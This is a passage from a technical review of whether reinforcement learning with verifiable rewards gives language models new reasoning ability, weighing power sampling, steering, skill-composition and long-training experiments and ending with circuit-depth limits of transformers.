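3. Accept the rewrite or keep the old version, according to the rule below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

If $x$ is the current text and $x'$ the rewrite, the algorithm accepts $x'$ with probability

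$$\min\left(1, \; \frac{p(x')^\alpha}{p(x)^\alpha} \cdot \frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}\right),$$

where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. The first fraction favours rewrites that the base model finds more likely. The second corrects for the fact that the proposal step produces some texts more readily than others. The algorithm sometimes accepts a less likely text, which helps it avoid getting stuck on the first decent answer. With enough repetitions its output would follow the power distribution, but there is no guarantee that ten are enough.

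With $N$ rewrites per block, blocks of $B$ tokens and an answer of $T$ tokens, the method generates about $NT/(4B)$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. In Karan and Du's experiments, answers on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, which gives a multiplier of 8.84. The multiplier is proportional to answer length, so at the same settings an answer of 6,500 tokens would require generating about 85 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

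### How close it comes to RLVR

Karan and Du compared power sampling with models that had gone through GRPO training on mathematics problems. These are their results for two base models, in percent of problems solved with one final answer each:

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
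| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (code) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval (code) | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling closes about 87% of the gap between each base model and its trained version. But lowering the temperature, which takes almost no extra compute, closes 67% of the gap for the mathematics model and 54% for the general one. Much of the apparent gain from RLVR here therefore comes from comparing it with base models sampled at a temperature of 1, which is a poor way to run them.

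The coding results are less convincing than they look. The GRPO models were trained only on mathematics, so beating them at code doesn't show that power sampling can replace RLVR on code. The two base models also have identical scores on both HumanEval and GPQA, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 32.9% on HumanEval for the mathematics model but 64.0% for the general one, which is higher than either power sampling or GRPO in the table. Karan and Du's largest advantage over GRPO, 73.2% against 13.4% on HumanEval, is with Phi-3.5-mini, which GRPO had made worse at coding. Phi-3.5-mini had also already been instruction-tuned, not just pretrained.

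The MATH500 result is solid enough to count as evidence for latent ability, though it's an easy case. Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B solves about 96% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so the model can clearly produce the correct solutions already, and power sampling only has to make it do so reliably. Karan and Du's pass@k curves are consistent with this. For the mathematics model, power sampling beats GRPO at every $k$ above 1 and matches the base model at large $k$.

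### Faster versions, and what does the work

The original sampler is slow even for the number of tokens it generates, because each rewrite can start only after the previous one finishes. In tests by Azizi and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, it took 28.3 times as long as ordinary sampling. Their method generates many candidate answers in parallel, periodically copying those with the highest weights under the power distribution and dropping the others. It took 1.61 times as long as ordinary sampling and scored 71.5%, against 70.6% for the original. It still has to do the computation for every candidate, but a graphics processor can do much of it at once.

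Other versions reduce computation in different ways. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses trial continuations to estimate how promising each possible next token is, and takes about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as standard decoding. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites only around tokens where the base model's predictions are uncertain, since rewriting text predicted with high confidence mostly reproduces it. The paper reports speedups of up to 12.6 times over the original method, and the best or joint-best accuracy in five of nine combinations of model and benchmark.

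It now seems doubtful that any of these methods work for the reason Karan and Du gave. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that the samplers don't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of compute. When they ran the parallel method with 64 candidates, the final candidates came from only six distinct beginnings. They then tried a much cruder method, which generates 16 candidates at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps and duplicates the four most likely under the base model. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, this scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for the parallel power sampler and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

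Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution directly, with the base model's own probabilities as the only reward. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into giving uselessly short answers. Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so short texts have an advantage that the exponent magnifies. The samplers avoid this problem because they don't sample exactly from the power distribution. On the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the training raised MATH500 accuracy from 73.1% to 78.4%. A milder exponent of 1.5 improved pass@k at large $k$, which suggests that some sharpening can bring out solutions that ordinary sampling rarely produces.

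These findings leave the argument for latent ability mostly intact, since crude selection by likelihood also uses only the base model. But they weaken the idea that RLVR amounts to sampling from a power distribution. RLVR often makes answers longer, while following the power distribution faithfully made the base model's answers far shorter.

### Where power sampling fails

These base models already do fairly well on MATH500. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried power sampling on AIME competition problems, of which Qwen3-4B-Base solves only about one in ten on its first attempt. They used 120 problems from 2022 to 2025, limited each answer to 8,192 tokens, and compared the base model with a version they had trained with GRPO.

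On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.00%, while greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, scored 11.11%. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling scored 13.75%, greedy decoding 13.33% and ordinary sampling 9.58%. GRPO scored 19.32% across all 120 problems. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling was slightly worse than ordinary sampling on the 2025 problems and clearly worse on the 2024 problems.

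Even on MATH500, the sampler raised the 4B model's score only from 71.1% to 73.5%, closing 18% of the gap to GRPO's 84.4%. These results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues' baseline already includes some of the benefit of sharpening. Their ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens.

This is strong evidence against power sampling as a general substitute for RLVR, but much weaker evidence that the base model lacks the ability. Given 256 attempts per problem, the same base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the GRPO model 61.4%. Some of those successes are probably lucky guesses, but the base model seems able to produce many correct solutions. However, it doesn't reliably assign them a higher probability than the wrong ones.

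The sampler may also have had too little computation for answers of this length. Zhang and colleagues kept Karan and Du's 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, but with a limit of 8,192 tokens each block is 512 tokens long, so a given length of text gets fewer rewrites. The share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12.2% with ordinary sampling to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled to 13.1%. More computation might help, but it might also favour repetitive text even more, because language models often give repetition a high probability.

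### The decisions the base model would not make

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the smallest change that would recover the gain from GRPO. In their main experiment, the base model and the GRPO model are given the same problem and partial answer, and a program compares their most probable next tokens. If these match, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the program inserts the GRPO model's most probable token. Both models then continue from the resulting text.

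The program inserted the GRPO model's choice for only about 4% of tokens, but accuracy on the 120 AIME problems rose from 10.00% to 18.44%. That increase is 90.5% of the gain from GRPO, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%. The average answer also grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly as long as the GRPO model's, so a few inserted tokens can evidently affect much of what the base model writes after them.

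Some of the effect comes from the first word. The GRPO model tends to begin with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way, with no other insertions, raised its accuracy to 13.23%. This is good evidence of latent ability, because one fixed word can't contain any information about the problem. But the first word recovers only about a third of the gain, and the later insertions add another 5.2 percentage points.

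Those later choices are hard to imitate. When Zhang and colleagues kept the opening but used the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, accuracy was 14.74%, so most of the further improvement depends on the GRPO model's choice of token. Accuracy fell to 4.48% when they tried to reproduce the habit of stopping to check by inserting "Wait" whenever the base model began a new section after a formula. In the successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the insertions were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses or similar reflective words.

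This makes the claim of latent ability more precise but also weaker. The base model writes 96% of the text, so it can do nearly all of the work once it is on a good path. But the GRPO model runs at every step and chooses the other 4%, around 250 tokens in an average answer. That is a lot of help from a model that has learned from checked answers, and the base model cannot supply it alone.

When the two models favour different tokens, the base model may still sometimes choose the GRPO model's favourite. For example, it may give that token a probability of 45% and its own favourite 50%. Small differences can still add up. If a solution depended on 20 choices and the base model made each one correctly half the time, it would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. Nobody knows how many of the 250 insertions matter this much, but the number must often be small, since the base model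 solves many of the problems within 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't claim that GRPO created reasoning paths the base model lacked.

With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, while the GRPO model alone solved 61.4%. The combined system's lead over the base model was about the same size but could be due to chance. GRPO's choices can therefore be useful even where the GRPO model itself has no advantage at large $k$. The crossing pass@k curves can't show this because they compare the two models only as complete systems.

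### Steering the network from inside

Other researchers have changed a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing each token. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can push the model towards a behaviour such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used steering vectors in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* to test whether base models already have the behaviours that reasoning models show.

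They first used each reasoning model's activations to sort the sentences it writes into 5 to 15 types. For each type, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token where the two models' predictions differ. The base model then worked on new problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the predictions differed, the program used the reasoning model's activations to identify the type of reasoning needed and added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

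For the four pairs whose reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning alone, the steered base models recovered about 76% of the gap on average across three mathematics benchmarks. For the other five pairs, whose reasoning model was trained on worked demonstrations (distillation), they recovered about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. This agrees with the difference Yue and colleagues found between the two kinds of training.

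Results vary considerably around the average. On MATH500, the smallest model recovered 95% of the 9-point gap between its base and trained versions. The largest, with 32 billion weights, went from 61.1% to 81.8% while its trained version scored 95.8%, so it recovered 60% of a 35-point gap. The remaining gap was thus largest where reinforcement learning raised scores the most, and it could reflect new ability or a limitation of the vectors.

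Control experiments show that the choice of vectors matters. Adding random vectors of the same size made the base model worse, and applying a randomly chosen type of reasoning cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The second control also shows how much the recovery depends on the reasoning model's guidance. Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering can't simply feed the base model the answer, because it affects only 5% to 12% of tokens with a handful of vectors. Nothing suggests that this happens, but sparse steering alone doesn't rule it out. A choice among 15 vectors can carry almost 4 bits of information, so 50 such choices could in principle carry far more than a short numerical answer needs.

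The experiment shows that a base model's weights can carry out useful reasoning steps when steered at the right time. It doesn't show that the base model would ever take those steps without help. The vectors come from training on the reasoning model's tokens. Low recovery for distilled models might only mean that this kind of vector is bad at capturing what those models learned.

Zhang and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that reinforcement learning teaches "when". They could predict fairly accurately where the two models' next-token probabilities would differ most from the base model's uncertainty alone. But power sampling confined to those places scored no better than ordinary sampling. Knowing where to intervene wasn't enough, because the base model lacked a way to choose the right token there.

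### Watching for internal change during training

If RLVR gave a model new reasoning ability, one might expect its internal representations to change during training. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for such a change in OLMo-2-1B, a small instruction-tuned model, using 13 checkpoints from its RLVR run. They planted arithmetic errors in solutions to grade-school word problems and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the model's activations.

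The probes worked about equally well throughout. For errors in which a number was too large by 3, their score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for the two other types of error showed no clear trend either. Bangera and Gupta also trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. These scored 0.93 on activations at the final answer but close to chance at intermediate steps. Bangera and Gupta infer that RLVR changed how the model produces its answer but not its reasoning.

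The stable probe scores are evidence about one narrow skill, but they don't establish that broader conclusion. A probe can show that information is present in the activations without showing that the model uses it. A model could represent errors equally well before and after training and still become better at correcting them, or at planning a solution. The change in behaviour was also small, so there may have been little new reasoning to detect. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems out of 128. The first checkpoint also comes from step 200, so the probes would miss any change before then.

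## The case that reinforcement learning produces new problem-solving

The run that Bangera and Gupta examined hardly changed how many problems the model solved, and several of the runs behind the sharpening view were short or used a narrow set of problems. Researchers on the other side think this is why those runs produced so little that was new. They accept that a model in RLVR learns only from its own attempts, but they hold that it can use those attempts to combine its skills, make each one more reliable and move on to harder problems, until it regularly solves problems its base model would almost never solve.

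### Longer training on more kinds of task

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) made the best-known version of this claim in *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a 1.5B model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Yue and colleagues' runs were less than a quarter as long and used only competition mathematics. Long RLVR runs tend to stall or collapse, so Liu and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. This let the model move far from its starting point, but only gradually.

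First-attempt accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in coding and 55 in logic puzzles. But the claim of new ability is based on pass@k. On some tasks, the starting model failed every attempt Liu and colleagues sampled, while the trained model succeeded. Their main example is boxnet, the box-moving puzzle, which the training did not include. Pass@k at large $k$ rose most on tasks where the starting model was weakest. It stayed level or fell on tasks that model already did well, including some of the mathematics, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

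ProRL therefore provides mixed evidence. Even the boxnet result is less clear-cut than it first looked, because the starting model solved some of these puzzles in Wu and colleagues' larger re-test, though fewer than the trained model did. Liu and colleagues also changed the length of training, the mix of tasks and the algorithm at once, so their main comparison can't show which of these mattered.

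### Learning a task from zero successes

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether GRPO can learn to solve a family of problems on which the starting model always fails. GRPO might be expected to leave such a family unsolved, because it learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. They used DELTA, a set of synthetic programming tasks. One family comes from Manufactoria, a puzzle game about routing robots through a factory, which they rewrote as a small programming language that the model was unlikely to have seen. Their starting model, an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, made more than a hundred attempts at each problem and failed every time.

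Training made no progress when only programs that passed all their tests earned a reward. The researchers then added a warm-up stage that gave programs partial credit for the tests they passed, before returning to rewarding only full solutions. Success stayed near zero for a long stretch of training and then rose quickly to almost 100%. They call this grokking, a term for sudden learning after a long period without visible progress.

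This is some of the best evidence that RL can take a model from practically no success on a kind of problem to reliable success, and the partial credit came from tests, not from a stronger model's solutions. Still, partial credit gives the training algorithm extra information about which failed programs came closest. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a program that passes nine tests out of ten gets the same score as one that passes none. Partial credit is available for code with a set of tests, but usually not for a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number. The new skill carried over to harder problems in the same family and to new combinations of practised skills, but poorly to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

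### Combining skills

A model that can do two things separately may still be unable to do one after the other. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills in this way. They wrote functions that transform text, for example by reversing or repeating it, and gave them meaningless names that didn't reveal what they did. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. Then they hid the definitions and used RL to train one copy of the model on single functions and another on nested pairs such as f(g(x)), rewarding only a correct final text.

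The copy trained with RL on nested pairs of functions went on to solve about 30% of problems with three nested functions and 15% of those with four, up from about 5% and 1%. The copy that practised single functions barely improved on nested ones. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to nested pairs, without RL, also did little for longer nests. On the harder problems, the RL model's lead over the original model grew with the number of attempts, so the original model did not catch up.

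Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a different conclusion. They used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, in which results wrap around and an arbitrary symbol stands for each number. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on these problems, but only one version's training included two-part problems, where the second part uses the answer to the first. They then trained both versions with RL on chains of three to five parts. The version trained on two-part problems improved substantially, while the other didn't improve at all, although it had the skills needed for the individual parts.

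*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried a third arrangement, using RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems that needed one or the other of two mathematical skills, but never on problems that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often rose a lot, including by nearly 70 points on puzzles about rotated polygons. Accuracy on combined problems mostly rose by only a few points, and it didn't rise at all on problems combining greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. The two most successful pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains shrank when the researchers replaced one of the skills with a similar one.

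| Experiment | What RL practised | What the test required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, single functions | One function at a time | Nested functions | Almost no gain |
| Yuan and colleagues, pairs | Two nested functions | Three or four nested functions | About 30% and 15% correct |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, with two-part examples in fine-tuning | Chains of 3–5 parts | Chains of 3–5 parts | Substantial gain |
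| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, without them | Chains of 3–5 parts | Chains of 3–5 parts | No gain |
| Sun and colleagues | Two skills separately | Both skills together | Mostly small gains |

The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. In both experiments where RL extended combinations of skills to longer forms, the model had practised the simplest combinations during RL or fine-tuning. When the model practised only the separate skills, it learned little about combining them.

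The findings truly conflict only on what happens when RL starts directly on combined problems. Yuan and colleagues started RL on pairs, which their model could occasionally solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three to five parts. If a model almost never solves such a chain, nearly every group of eight attempts contains no correct answer, and GRPO has no signal to train on. Their model was also much smaller, and they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. An obvious test would be to take the version that had never seen two-part problems and train it with RL on those before the longer chains. If it still failed to learn, that would be good evidence that RL needs demonstrations to teach combination, at least in a model of this size.

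### Finding a different strategy

Combining known skills is only modestly novel. Sun and colleagues also looked for a greater novelty, where the model has to drop a familiar method because it no longer works. In one case, the model trained on polynomials whose roots can be found by testing a list of candidate fractions, but the test polynomials needed a clever substitution instead.

RL improved accuracy on the familiar problems by up to 56 points, but accuracy on the others stayed low, often at zero. Accuracy rose 10 points on one set of problems, but the model's written solutions showed that it was still using the old method, on variants easy enough for that method to work. On another set, about the rank of matrices, the starting model already solved 70% of the test problems, and RL lowered this by 30 points.

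This doesn't show that RL can't find new strategies, because the training rewarded the old method and included no problems that needed the new one. DELTA tests discovery more fairly because its training rewarded progress on the difficult problems themselves.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main experiment is harder to explain away. Their problems come in two types. Evaluation problems give a number and ask for the result of several operations, while inversion problems give the result and ask for the original number. A model can work forwards through the operations, which suits evaluation, or backwards, which suits inversion. The researchers fine-tuned one model on forward solutions only, one on backward solutions only and one on a mixture, all on problems of 2 to 5 operations. They then applied RL to problems of 6 to 9 operations, with both types equally common. Accuracy on the longer problems,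 in percent, changed as follows:

| Fine-tuned on | Evaluation, before RL | Evaluation, after RL | Inversion, before RL | Inversion, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward solutions | 97.1 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Backward solutions | 11.9 | 11.6 | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 | 97.1 | 27.1 | 94.1 |

The model fine-tuned on both methods learned within about 40 steps to match the method to the problem. The models fine-tuned on one method never found the other, although RL would have rewarded them for using it on half of all problems. But the fine-tuning had repeated the same 2,048 examples up to 20 times. Training a small model so heavily on one method probably leaves little variety in its solutions, and a model pretrained on many kinds of solution may have more alternatives to draw on.

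The same table also shows the backward model improving from 39% to 96% on inversion problems longer than any in its fine-tuning. This gain required RL on problems of that length, since RL on short problems lowered the score to 26%. The model still used the method it had learned, but much more reliably.

### Twenty steps at even odds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how dependability alone could make unsolvable problems solvable. Suppose a problem takes $M$ steps, and that step $j$ succeeds with probability $p_j$ regardless of how the others turned out. The chance of a complete solution is then the product

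$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_M.$$

Modest changes in the individual steps add up to enormous changes in the whole. For a problem with 20 equally difficult steps, the figures are:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole problem | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% (about one in a million) | 0.02% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 18% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 95% |
| 90% | 12% | over 99.9% |

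If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 50% of the time, a correct solution would normally never appear in evaluation or training. At 90% per step, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 65% of the time, so RLVR can work on the problem directly. The model can improve from 50% to 90% by practising on shorter problems, where successes are common, without solving any 20-step problem along the way.

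The results on inversion problems in *Select and Improve* are consistent with this. The problems took 7.5 operations on average, so going from 39% to 96% correct corresponds to raising the success rate per operation from roughly 88% to 99.5%.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on four invented algebraic systems. In one, the model combines triples of letters by adding their positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z, so A, C, Z and B, B, C give B, D, B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps, only on problems with a single operation, and tested them on problems with two to five. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% rose to a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average among those that rose was 60%. The success rate on whole problems also correlated closely with the product of the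 success rates on their steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

The multiplicative argument predicts both this result and the apparently contrary one from Yuan and colleagues, whose model gained almost nothing from practising single functions. Improvement has to come from whichever part is weak. Yuan and colleagues' model had already learned the single functions well, but nesting them held it back. In the algebra experiment, the single operations were the weak part, with rewards near zero when training began, while working through a row of operations one by one is familiar from ordinary arithmetic.

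The 22.6% figure needs some caution. Wang and colleagues call a problem unsolvable after 128 failed attempts, but that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%. They give the example of a five-step problem with a 30% chance of success at each step, or 0.24% overall, and say that a model would solve it zero times in 128 attempts. In fact, about 27% of such tests would find at least one success. The checker also required the final answer in a particular format, and a model that learned this format on single operations would do better on longer problems for that reason alone. But a rise from below 2.3% to an average of 60% is far too large for luck to explain.

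Whether this counts as sharpening or creation depends on whether one counts a single step or a complete solution as the output. RL makes the model favour steps that it already takes some of the time, which is sharpening. But the base model would produce the complete solution only once in a million attempts, so at that level the trained model does something new by any standard that takes compute into account. Wang and colleagues describe RLVR as an amplifier at the small scale that becomes a creator at the large scale. That description seems right, though someone who holds the sharpening view could accept every number in their paper.

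A better objection to the claim that reinforcement learning creates new ability is that a base model that gets each step right half the time may not need training to do better. Suppose the correct continuation has a probability of 50% at every step, and the rest is spread over several wrong ones. Taking the most likely continuation each time then gives the right answer on every attempt, and the one-in-a-million figure only reflects a poor way of sampling. But the same method fails every time if a wrong continuation is slightly more likely than the correct one at some step, and real problems seem to contain plenty of such steps. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on AIME problems, always taking the most likely token hardly improved on ordinary sampling, while GRPO nearly doubled the base model's accuracy.

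The argument also doesn't extend to solutions that need a step the model almost never produces. If 19 of the 20 steps succeed 90% of the time and the last has a probability of one in a million, the whole solution comes up about once in seven million attempts. Making the other 19 steps perfectly reliable would only raise that to one in a million. This is consistent with the forward-only and backward-only models, which became excellent at their own method without finding the other. DELTA got further because partial credit gave the model some reward before it had a complete solution.

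### Following the problems that the base model never solved

Experiments with invented tasks show what RL can do under favourable conditions. To test whether the same happens in ordinary RLVR, researchers can list the problems a base model fails on every attempt and retest them during training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, training it on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 passes, with eight attempts per problem in each pass.

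Their starting point is that a fall in total pass@256 doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new, because standard RLVR spends most of its effort where pass@256 can't improve. For a problem with success rate $p$, the benefit to pass@k of raising $p$ a little is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

With $k = 256$, the rate at which pass@k rises with $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 256 when $p$ is zero and almost zero when $p$ is one in eight. So once a problem has one success in a group of eight, its pass@256 is probably already close to 100%. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable on it, but also makes the model's answers less varied, which reduces successes on other problems. Between the 5th and 20th training pass, average first-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell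 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

On three benchmarks that were not part of the training, the base model had failed 256 times out of 256 on 265 problems. Testing the trained model on those problems, again with 256 attempts each, gave these results:

| | After 2 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | 70 (26.4%) | 38 (14.3%) |
| Solved at least twice | 27 | 17 |
| Solved at least five times | 3 | 3 |

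Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that RLVR expands what the model can solve. By the end of training, however, the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved, so the total number of solved problems fell.

Much of the gain could be luck. Chen and colleagues calculate that a model that hasn't changed would have a 50% chance of going from no successes on a problem to one. The chance falls to about 3% for five successes, but with hundreds of problems in the test, a few could still improve that much by chance.

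The base model's scores give a rough estimate of how many more problems it might solve by luck. Going from 128 to 256 attempts, it solved about 38 more problems on these three benchmarks. If the trend continued, another 256 attempts would add perhaps 30. The 38 problems solved at the end of training are therefore about what the unchanged base model might have gained from another 256 attempts. The 70 solved after two passes are about twice as many, which suggests real improvement early in training. Some of the 265 unsolved problems may also have been formatting failures, since the more lenient scoring in the paper's main results implies only about 211 unsolved.

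The evidence for losses is stronger. The base model produced at least five correct solutions for 32 of the 152 lost problems, so chance is unlikely to explain most of those 32 losses.

Chen and colleagues then trained a version only on problems where all eight attempts in the current group failed. GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, but this version used a rule that gives every wrong attempt a negative reward. It reached a higher pass@256 than the base model on both benchmarks in this test. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

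This result is surprising because the updates contained no correct solutions, so they could only make wrong attempts less likely. That may help a model reach solutions it rarely tried, but it can't teach a method by reinforcing it. Some of the selected problems were also within reach. A problem with a pass@256 of 99% still yields no correct solutions in a group of eight attempts about 87% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that training on hard problems can expand the set of problems a model solves within 256 attempts, but not that the added solutions were beyond the base model.

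A milder version, which also keeps problems with one to three successes in eight, avoids most of the losses. On OlympiadBench, it raised first-attempt accuracy from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 unchanged at 78.5%, while a standard RLVR method lowered pass@256 to 68.7%. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is a difference of three problems in one training run. These results agree with Xu and colleagues' finding that different weighting can prevent the narrowing, but they are much weaker as evidence of new problem-solving.

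### Help from a teacher

Another way to avoid empty groups is to show the model a few solutions first. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 256 attempts per training problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. A teacher model then wrote worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those solutions before applying GRPO. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five starting models, some of which had already had instruction tuning or distillation.

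Pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, 538 problems went unsolved in 256 attempts before training, and 226 of these had at least one correct answer afterwards. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so about 38 problems that had been solved before training went unsolved afterwards.

We can't tell how much of this came from RL, because Cai and colleagues compare their full method with ordinary RLVR but not with a model that studied the teacher's solutions and had no RL. Distillation can raise pass@k at every number of attempts, so the teacher could account for much of the gain. Fewer than 110 solutions per model is very little material for teaching mathematics, but it may be enough to teach a style of working. The teacher was instructed to include a check halfway through, a second approach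 and a boxed final answer, all of which could help a model on problems it was already close to solving.

Some of the starting scores also look too low to measure ability. DeepSeek reports that its distilled version of Qwen3-8B solves about 86% of AIME 2024 problems per attempt. In Cai and colleagues' tests, where it was one of the starting models, it solved none of them on the first attempt and 16.7% within 256 attempts. Something in the set-up must have held it back, perhaps a limit that cut its answers short, and this model accounts for 161 of the 538 unsolved problems. Cai and colleagues also list 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its reported pass@256 scores imply 53.

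In some cases, one can separate what first taught a skill from what extended it. In *Select and Improve*, worked examples taught the model to handle two-part problems, and RL extended this to chains of up to five parts without further demonstrations. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, RL both taught the skill and extended it, although the model already knew every function it had to combine.

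## The case that run-time computation itself adds ability

One argument is that a network that answers at once can complete only a limited kind of computation, and that a chain of thought lets the same weights go beyond that limit. If that is right, the limit applies to base models as much as to models trained with RLVR, because it comes from how the network is built. This argument is separate from the dispute over RLVR, which is about where the ability in a model's weights comes from.

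### Why an immediate answer is shallow

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B, for example). Each layer works on all the tokens at once, using the output of the layer below. A longer question gives each layer more tokens to process but doesn't add layers. The network can therefore perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces the first token of its answer.

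Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute one bit. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, reports that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC0, as long as their numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

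TC0 includes some substantial problems, such as multiplying two long numbers or adding a long list of numbers, because circuits can do most of the work in parallel. Problems where each step needs the previous step's result are more likely to fall outside it.

### Following a sequence of swaps

Suppose five balls, A to E, lie in positions 1 to 5, and someone swaps them in pairs. The task is to say where ball A ends up.

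| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 4 | D C A B E |
| 3 and 5 | D C E B A |
| 2 and 4 | D B E C A |

Ball A ends up in position 5. A model that writes out the rows only has to apply one swap to the previous row at each step, which is easy. To answer at once, it would have to work out the combined effect of all the swaps within its fixed number of layers.

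*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a more general version of this task. Each move can rearrange the five items in any way, which takes at most four swaps, and the transformer must determine whether the items end up where they started. Li and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture holds, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for sequences of every length without intermediate steps. A transformer can do it if it first writes a chain of thought about as long as the sequence.

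The theorem implies that any fixed number of layers will be too few once the sequence is long enough, but it does not rule out today's models succeeding on 1,000 moves. A network could combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This would take only ten rounds for 1,000 moves, and a 28-layer network might have enough layers for that.

### What each written token adds

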